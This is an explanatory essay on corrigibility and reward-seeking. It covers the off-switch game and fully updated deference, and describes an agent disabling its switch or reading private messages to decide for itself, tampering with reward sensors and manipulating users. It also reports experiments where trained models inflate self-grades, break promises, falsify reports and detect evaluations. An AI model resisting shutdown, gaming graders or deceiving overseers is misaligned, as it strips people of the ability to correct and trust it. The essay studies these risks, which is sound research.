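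"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game (CIRL) in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The robot always tries to maximise the person's reward, and gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. Both gain when the robot understands the reward, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask.

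In one version, a person who wants paperclips and staples first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes the person chose this way infers only that θ is above 0.5, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The person could instead make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less. A robot that understands this as a sign of near indifference then makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2.

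The robot in this game needs to know how the person teaches. If it mistakes a lesson for ordinary work, or the reverse, it draws the wrong conclusion.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to explain why a robot might let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an act with value *U* to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

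Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −15 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 15 = 0$$

If the person knows the true value and chooses accordingly, they will allow the act when it is good and veto it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, the robot's incentive to wait for such a person is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

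This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Waiting for the person helps because their decision carries information about *U*. If the robot waited instead for lightning that was as likely to switch it off before a good act as before a bad one, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

The incentive gets smaller as the robot becomes more confident, and a person who makes mistakes can eliminate it. With the same payoffs, and a person who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, the values are:

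| Probability that the act is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 7.45 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Above about 97%, this robot would disable the switch rather than wait for the person. That can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

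Designers could keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but then it would be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

The table shows why critics doubt that uncertainty can keep an agent under control. The agent defers because it has something to learn from the person, so it stops deferring once it has learned everything it expects to learn, a problem known as fully updated deference.

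The incentive to disable the switch can arise well before the agent is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person at the switch is the only source of information about *U* in their model. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. In the example where the act has a 60% chance of being good, waiting is worth 5.4 if the person errs 5% of the time. If reading the person's private messages would give the right answer 99% of the time, disabling the switch and reading them is worth 5.88.

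One reply is that an agent with nothing left to learn knows what people want, so they have little reason to stop it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable for such an agent to disobey, as Smitha Milli and colleagues argued, or a flaw, as Ryan Carey argued. Milli's side is right if the agent's beliefs are sound, because it then overrules people only when it expects them to be mistaken. But an off switch is most useful when the agent's beliefs are unsound.

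### Confident and wrong

An agent can become almost certain of a wrong answer. Suppose it assumes that people press the button for what they want 90% of the time, but someone has swapped the labels on the two buttons. If the agent started with even odds, then after ten presses it considers the wrong goal about 3.5 billion times as probable as the right one.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a robot that can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is either 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows which, but the robot considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus into a plus, and the robot believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

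The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and treats the person's instructions as evidence about it. But that evidence can only move its estimate between 2 and 54, and even 2 is better than the safe option or being off, so the robot ignores every order to stop. In 5% of cases, the code is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases earn at most 2, so the average result is negative whatever the person does.

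Carey compares this with a robot that always shuts down on command, whatever it believes. The person can order the safe option and switch the robot off if it starts on the risky one. This strategy earns 1 when the code is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.9. The protection fails if the faulty robot can reach the risky option by a route that avoids the switch. Even if the designers compensated the robot for shutting down by giving it the reward it would otherwise have expected, it would still take the detour for any gain, however small.

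The hard-coded switch seems the better safeguard, because it depends on one small piece of code. Carey argues that designers could verify such a module, whereas the guarantees for a value learner depend on its entire prior and reward model. *Human Control* (2023) shows how much those guarantees require. It proves that a CIRL agent never keeps running when a vigilant person would have asked it to stop, if four conditions hold:

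- The agent can work out a hidden variable that may influence the person's decision.
- The agent controls whether it shuts down.
- The person never asks it to shut down when carrying on would be better.
- The agent knows everything else that the person has observed.

People press switches by mistake and notice things that robots miss, so an ordinary household would often break the last two.

Uncertainty about the goal can still be useful. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyses agents that are uncertain about the state of the world but take their reward function as given. In its setting, an agent earns nothing after shutting down, while even catastrophic states earn a positive reward. The agent can also rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could normally earn. An agent that maximises expected reward would continue through a catastrophe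 rather than shut down, and if it cares enough about the future, it will rewire its reward. More accurate knowledge of the world wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the reward function.

### Back to the rocks and diamonds

The grid from Everitt and colleagues shows what an agent gains by learning its goal. One agent ignored future changes to its reward function, and it accepted the user's correction only because it happened to walk past. The paper also describes two kinds of agent that can plan for corrections.

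A **direct learner** tries to maximise the reward the user intended and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of corrections, the agent would ignore it. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible motive for influencing the corrections is to make them more informative about the intended goal. This result rests on assumptions like those made for the earlier agents: the corrections are private, reveal nothing about how the world works and don't themselves affect the reward.

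A **counterfactual agent** estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then pursues that reward function in the real world. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the user would have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects them. Nothing it does now can change what would have happened under the other policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user. This result requires similar assumptions about the agent's reward function.

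Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that wants more information might forcibly interrogate the user. The two designs also have different weaknesses. The direct learner never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how corrections relate to that reward, and the designers have to specify the relationship. They might assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but this assumption doesn't hold for corrections that the agent has tampered with.

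The counterfactual agent can learn how the user makes corrections, because it sees them. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. For example, if the agent breaks a vase while collecting diamonds and the user tells it to be careful with vases, it might ignore the warning because the user wouldn't have mentioned vases if it had stayed still.

### Manipulating the source

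Dewey's agent can influence the evidence about its goal, and Everitt and Hutter show how badly this can turn out. Their agent treats its reward as evidence about a true utility function. It uses *B* for its predictions about states and rewards, and *C* for its beliefs about utility functions, and it values an action at

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\,u(s)$$

If the agent receives reward *r* in state *s*, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give *s* exactly the value *r*. The last sum therefore always equals *r*, and *V*(*a*) is just the expected reward. The agent learns values but still behaves like an ordinary reward-seeker. If it played chess, it would make its sensor always report a win and conclude that its position must be a winning one.

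Their solution is to allow only actions for which the agent's predictions about reward match its beliefs about value:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every state *s* that the action could lead to. For example, if the chess player thinks there is a 50% chance that some position counts as a win, it should expect a reward of 1 half the time. If it has altered the sensor, it expects a reward of 1 every time, and the mismatch rules the action out. Everitt and Hutter prove that among the remaining actions, the agent chooses by the expected value of the state alone.

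The designers need to give the agent beliefs about value that match the predicted rewards whenever its sensor is accurate, but they don't need to list the ways it could tamper with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to construct such beliefs reliably, and their proof covers only a single action.

An agent shouldn't expect its choice of action to shift its beliefs about what is valuable in any particular direction. It may expect to learn something, but not that the answer it prefers is right. This constraint builds on Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which studies agents whose existing values lead them to manipulate how they acquire new ones. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to utility functions, but says this class may be too narrow.

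An agent can also make human preferences easier to satisfy by changing them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that correctly locates value in human preferences, and a drug that makes people want nothing but the drug. Giving everyone the drug would make their preferences very easy to satisfy. The agent wouldn't have to misread anyone, because people really would want the drug afterwards. An agent that served only their original preferences would have no such reason to drug them, but it might also ignore a sincere change of mind. Its designers would have to say which influences on a person are legitimate.

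Demski and Garrabrant summarise the pattern as "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". In 2017, Demski had described the resulting challenge as creating stable pointers to value. Such a pointer would refer indirectly to values the agent can't yet optimise directly, without giving the agent a reason to tamper with whatever the pointer refers to. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what a person's values correspond to in another agent's model. A stable pointer also has to keep pointing there while a capable agent acts on it.

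### The rule for reading evidence

In each of these methods, someone has to write a rule for how evidence relates to the goal. This rule is itself a specification, and it can be wrong in the same way as a reward function. An agent that is willing to revise its goal may still not question the rule.

Yudkowsky wanted the agent to doubt its own design as well. Under what he called causal validity semantics, the agent would regard its code as its programmers' attempt to build what they intended, so it would recognize that they might have got the rule wrong. But the agent has to start by trusting something, and at first it believes its programmers because they told it they are reliable.

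Yudkowsky considers this circularity real but not fatal. It limits how far the agent can trust its programmers. If the agent comes to see a 0.2% chance that they overstate everything, including their own reliability, nothing they tell it can raise its confidence above 99.8% unless it finds other reasons to trust them. Catching them in a deliberate lie would be worse, since they might have lied about the rule too.

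Everitt and colleagues suggest a more practical safeguard. An agent can learn its goal but plan as if nobody would change its method of learning, so it has no motive to prevent such a change. If the method starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function. This limits the damage from a bad method without requiring the agent to recognise the error, but someone else still has to notice it in time.

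### Goodhart's law and quantilization

Even a good estimate of the goal can fail when an agent optimises it as hard as possible. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as the tendency of optimisation to amplify small differences between what we ask for and what we want. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** The options with the highest scores tend to be the ones that the score overrates. The tallest basketball players are usually not as good as the general link between height and skill would suggest.
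- **Extremal.** A score that is accurate for ordinary options may be meaningless for extreme ones.
- **Causal.** Raising the score may not affect the goal. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent may manipulate the score.

Bayesian reasoning can correct the first of these if the agent's model is right. Suppose the true values of the options vary around 0, typically by about 1, and each measurement is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. An option that measures 9 is then almost certainly worth −1, and one that measures −8.5 is almost certainly worth 1.5. The agent should pick the second, although its measurement is much lower. The correction can fail if the agent's model of the errors is wrong, and the model is most likely to be wrong for extreme options.

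Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is a way to optimise less hard. It requires a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the things people normally do, for which the average error of the score is at most *c*. The agent ranks the actions by their score, keeps only the best fraction *f* of the distribution, and picks at random from those. This makes each action at most 1/*f* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so

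$$\text{expected overestimate} \;\le\; \frac{c}{f}$$

For example, suppose 999 of 1,000 equally likely plans are scored correctly, and one scores 20 points too high because of a flaw in the scoring. The average error *c* is 0.02. If that plan has the highest score, an agent that always picks the top-scoring plan will choose it and be wrong by 20 points. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% will choose it one time in ten, for an average error of 2. Picking from the top 10% lowers the average error to 0.2, but the agent gives up more of the benefit of choosing well.

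The bound holds even if the agent has no idea which plan is flawed. But someone has to supply the trusted distribution, estimate *c* and decide how much error is acceptable. The bound applies only to the average, so a single choice can still be disastrous, and an agent that makes thousands of choices will eventually draw the flawed plan. Demski and Garrabrant add that designers may be tempted to lower *f*, because each reduction seems to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. A quantilizing agent also has no special reason to keep this limit when it improves itself or builds a successor.

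## Do trained agents pursue the goal or the measurement of it?

AIXI maximises reward because Hutter defined it that way, but nobody writes down what a trained network pursues, so researchers have to find out by experiment. A network that earns high reward in a way its designers didn't want may represent its grader (the person or program that scores its output) and aim for a high score from it. Alternatively, it may just have a habit that training happened to reinforce. Many experiments show only the behaviour, which fits both explanations.

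### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with conditions under which controlling the reward channel earns more expected reward than doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent observes. One action, *a*_w, controls the observation directly, is always available and has an expected reward of 1 in every state. Task actions affect observations only by changing the world, and their expected reward never exceeds some limit *r*_task below 1.

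Always choosing *a*_w is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no plan can be worth more. A task action *a* earns at most *r*_task now and γ/(1 − γ) later. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking *a* in state *s* and choosing optimally from then on,

$$Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \Big(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward on each honest step. This holds for every discount factor γ, so making the agent short-sighted doesn't help. Short-sightedness helped in Cohen and colleagues' case because their agent had to risk some reward to find out whether tampering worked, whereas this agent already knows.

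The proof concerns an agent that maximises observed reward. To see what training produces, Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three ways:

| Arm | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

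On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade arm rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control arm, both were about 0.20. The models' grades for their summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade arm and by 0.55 in the Honest arm, so they overrated their summaries even when the grades didn't count. Some of that 0.55 may come from the scale, because a good summary can share few words with the reference. For film reviews, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 in the Selfgrade arm. In the Honest arm, the gap was close to zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks in the Selfgrade arm, but Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

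Africa and Ting take these results to confirm their proof, but a learned habit explains them equally well. The Honest and Selfgrade arms used the same prompts, so the models never read that their grades set their reward. High grades led to high reward, so training made high grades more likely. The low accuracy also doesn't show that Llama preferred good grades to good summaries, because the reward in the Selfgrade arm didn't depend on accuracy.

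A less direct setup had more varied results. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to rate each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the answer's reward. The rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number, so training didn't directly reinforce high ratings. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. In one, the model praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10", which looks like an attempt to sway the grader. Models in other runs claimed to have feelings or produced hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it suggests that control over the reward doesn't determine what a model learns to do with it.

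*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested models in four training environments with exploitable flaws, including reward tampering and self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Researchers had seen similar behaviour in simulated worlds. In one of DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), agents learned to stand on a square that made every tomato plant look watered. In REALab, a DeepMind platform from 2020, feedback passed through blocks that the agent could push, and agents trained by standard methods learned to push them. These results describe the agents' behaviour and don't show that any of them had a concept of reward.

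### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whether an agent aims at reward or acts from habit affects how we should expect it to behave when the grader's preferences change. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means earning high reward in ways the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn high reward and acting on it. The agent in a well-known boat-racing game hacks its reward by going round in circles, without any concept of a grader. A coding model that refrains from cheating only because it expects a grader to catch it is seeking reward, even though it behaves well.

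Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for this with Meinke. It works as follows:

1. Generate about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, from a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of code. Generate as many in which another party, such as the users, wants the opposite style. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences.
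2. Train one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on sets with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use the style.

If *R* is the share of answers in style *f*, the result is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

The gap is zero for a model with a fixed habit and positive for one that favors the grader. The second party is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might predict that users share them. In early trials, models trained to please one party often did this.

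The researchers could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, much as *Epistemic Traps* used prompts to set a model's beliefs. But a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and the other parties compared with the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main sets.

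The promise task also served as a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its work. This time the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
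|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model mostly honest. In a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

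This is good evidence that the late checkpoint represented its grader and acted on that representation, since a habit of breaking promises wouldn't depend on what the grader rewards. Some of the model's written reasoning fits this reading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But the researchers picked such examples by hand, and a model can reason about a grader without acting on its conclusions.

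To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one of the styles, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than editing tests.

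Evidence from inside a model supports the same view. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 represents the grader internally, and that steering the model against this representation during training changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

### Other explanations for the grader gap

The documents about the grader may have been more convincing than the others. That could distort the gap at any one checkpoint, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew while the documents stayed the same.

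Later checkpoints might also be better at absorbing documents, or might reason for longer and so remember more of them. The small gaps between the other parties don't quite rule this out, because a model with no preference between following users and following EU law will show no gap between them, however well it remembers what users want and what the law requires. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and several others separately, and found that none adequately accounted for the results.

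The model's ultimate goal is harder to determine. A model might follow the grader because approval is its goal, or because doing so lets it get through training unmodified and keep some other goal. Both motivations would produce the same gap, and the researchers count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take several similar motivations at least as seriously, and that these carry different risks.

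The growth of the gap was also observed in a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not replicate. Olmo may not seek reward, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively to get reliable results, and warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

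These results support both sides of the dispute over whether reward becomes an agent's aim. Turner was right that training with reward doesn't have to produce a model that seeks it, but at least one large training run seems to have produced such a model. The experiments are still some way from the takeover of the reward signal that Cohen and colleagues describe, since using the quotation marks that a grader scores highest doesn't interfere with the grader itself.

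### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If designers always put a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, an agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. The designers can correct this by moving the coin around, because running right then stops earning reward. Varying the environment may not correct reward-seeking, because an agent that correctly guesses what each grader rewards does well in every environment.

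Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework is meant to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, concerns one possible pressure, with the hypothesis that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more diverse.

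A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model reasons about its grader with probability *p*, and training adjusts the log-odds of this directly. If answers with such reasoning earn *r*₁ on average and other answers earn *r*₀, the basic training formula that Turner discusses changes the log-odds by an average of

$$\eta\;p(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

per answer, where η sets the size of the steps. With an advantage of 0.3, the change is about 0.003η when *p* is 1% and 0.075η when *p* is 50%. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it is useful, and needs many answers to become common.

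Suppose training consists of 10,000 answers, split evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, a habit that is useful in only one of them can be reinforced on 1,000 answers. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced on only 10. A habit that is useful in every environment can be reinforced on all 10,000 answers in both cases.

*Physics of RL* reports that reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is very unlikely at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor.

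However, trying to do what the user asked is also useful in most environments, so varied training should strengthen that as well. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only when graders reward something other than what the user asked for, for example when a set of tests accepts a program that cheats. The outcome should therefore depend on how often graders are wrong as well as how varied the training is. The o3 results don't test the hypothesis, because the researchers compared stages of one run and didn't vary how diverse the training was. Theories of this kind could explain why reward-seeking spreads, but only experiments like theirs can show that a model has the trait.

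### Recognising a test

A language model's inputs can also be misleading, for instance when researchers invent a situation to see how the model will behave. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where the score is the chance of rating a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. Models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

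To recognise a test, a model has to infer what process produced its input. An agent has to do the same to suspect that its camera is being spoofed. But Needham and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and answering that question is easier than raising the doubt unprompted. Many tests also have a recognisable style, so a model may only have learned what tests look like, which would not help it detect a good photograph that a thief has put in front of a camera.

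This level of accuracy would also help little against rare deception. Suppose an agent flags 80% of fake inputs and 20% of genuine ones, and one input in 100 is fake. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, so acting on all of them would usually mean dismissing a genuine input.

Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic, whose monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. So a model that doesn't mention a test may still not have taken its inputs at face value, though these signs don't show what it did with the information.

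A model that suspects it is being evaluated may use that suspicion to please the grader instead of finding out what is true. When Højmark and colleagues described the grader's and users' preferences in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. Both models appeared loyal to someone other than the grader. OpenAI also reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

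The models in these experiments were much less suspicious of beliefs they had acquired in training. Højmark and colleagues searched the output of all their retrained models and found no clear case of a model doubting the false beliefs implanted in it, even though some were quite strange, such as that OpenAI's leadership regarded double quotation marks as a matter of core values. A model can question a claim in a prompt by comparing it with what it already believes, but a belief implanted in training is already part of what it would use for comparison. Højmark and colleagues think more capable models might still learn to notice when training has changed their beliefs.
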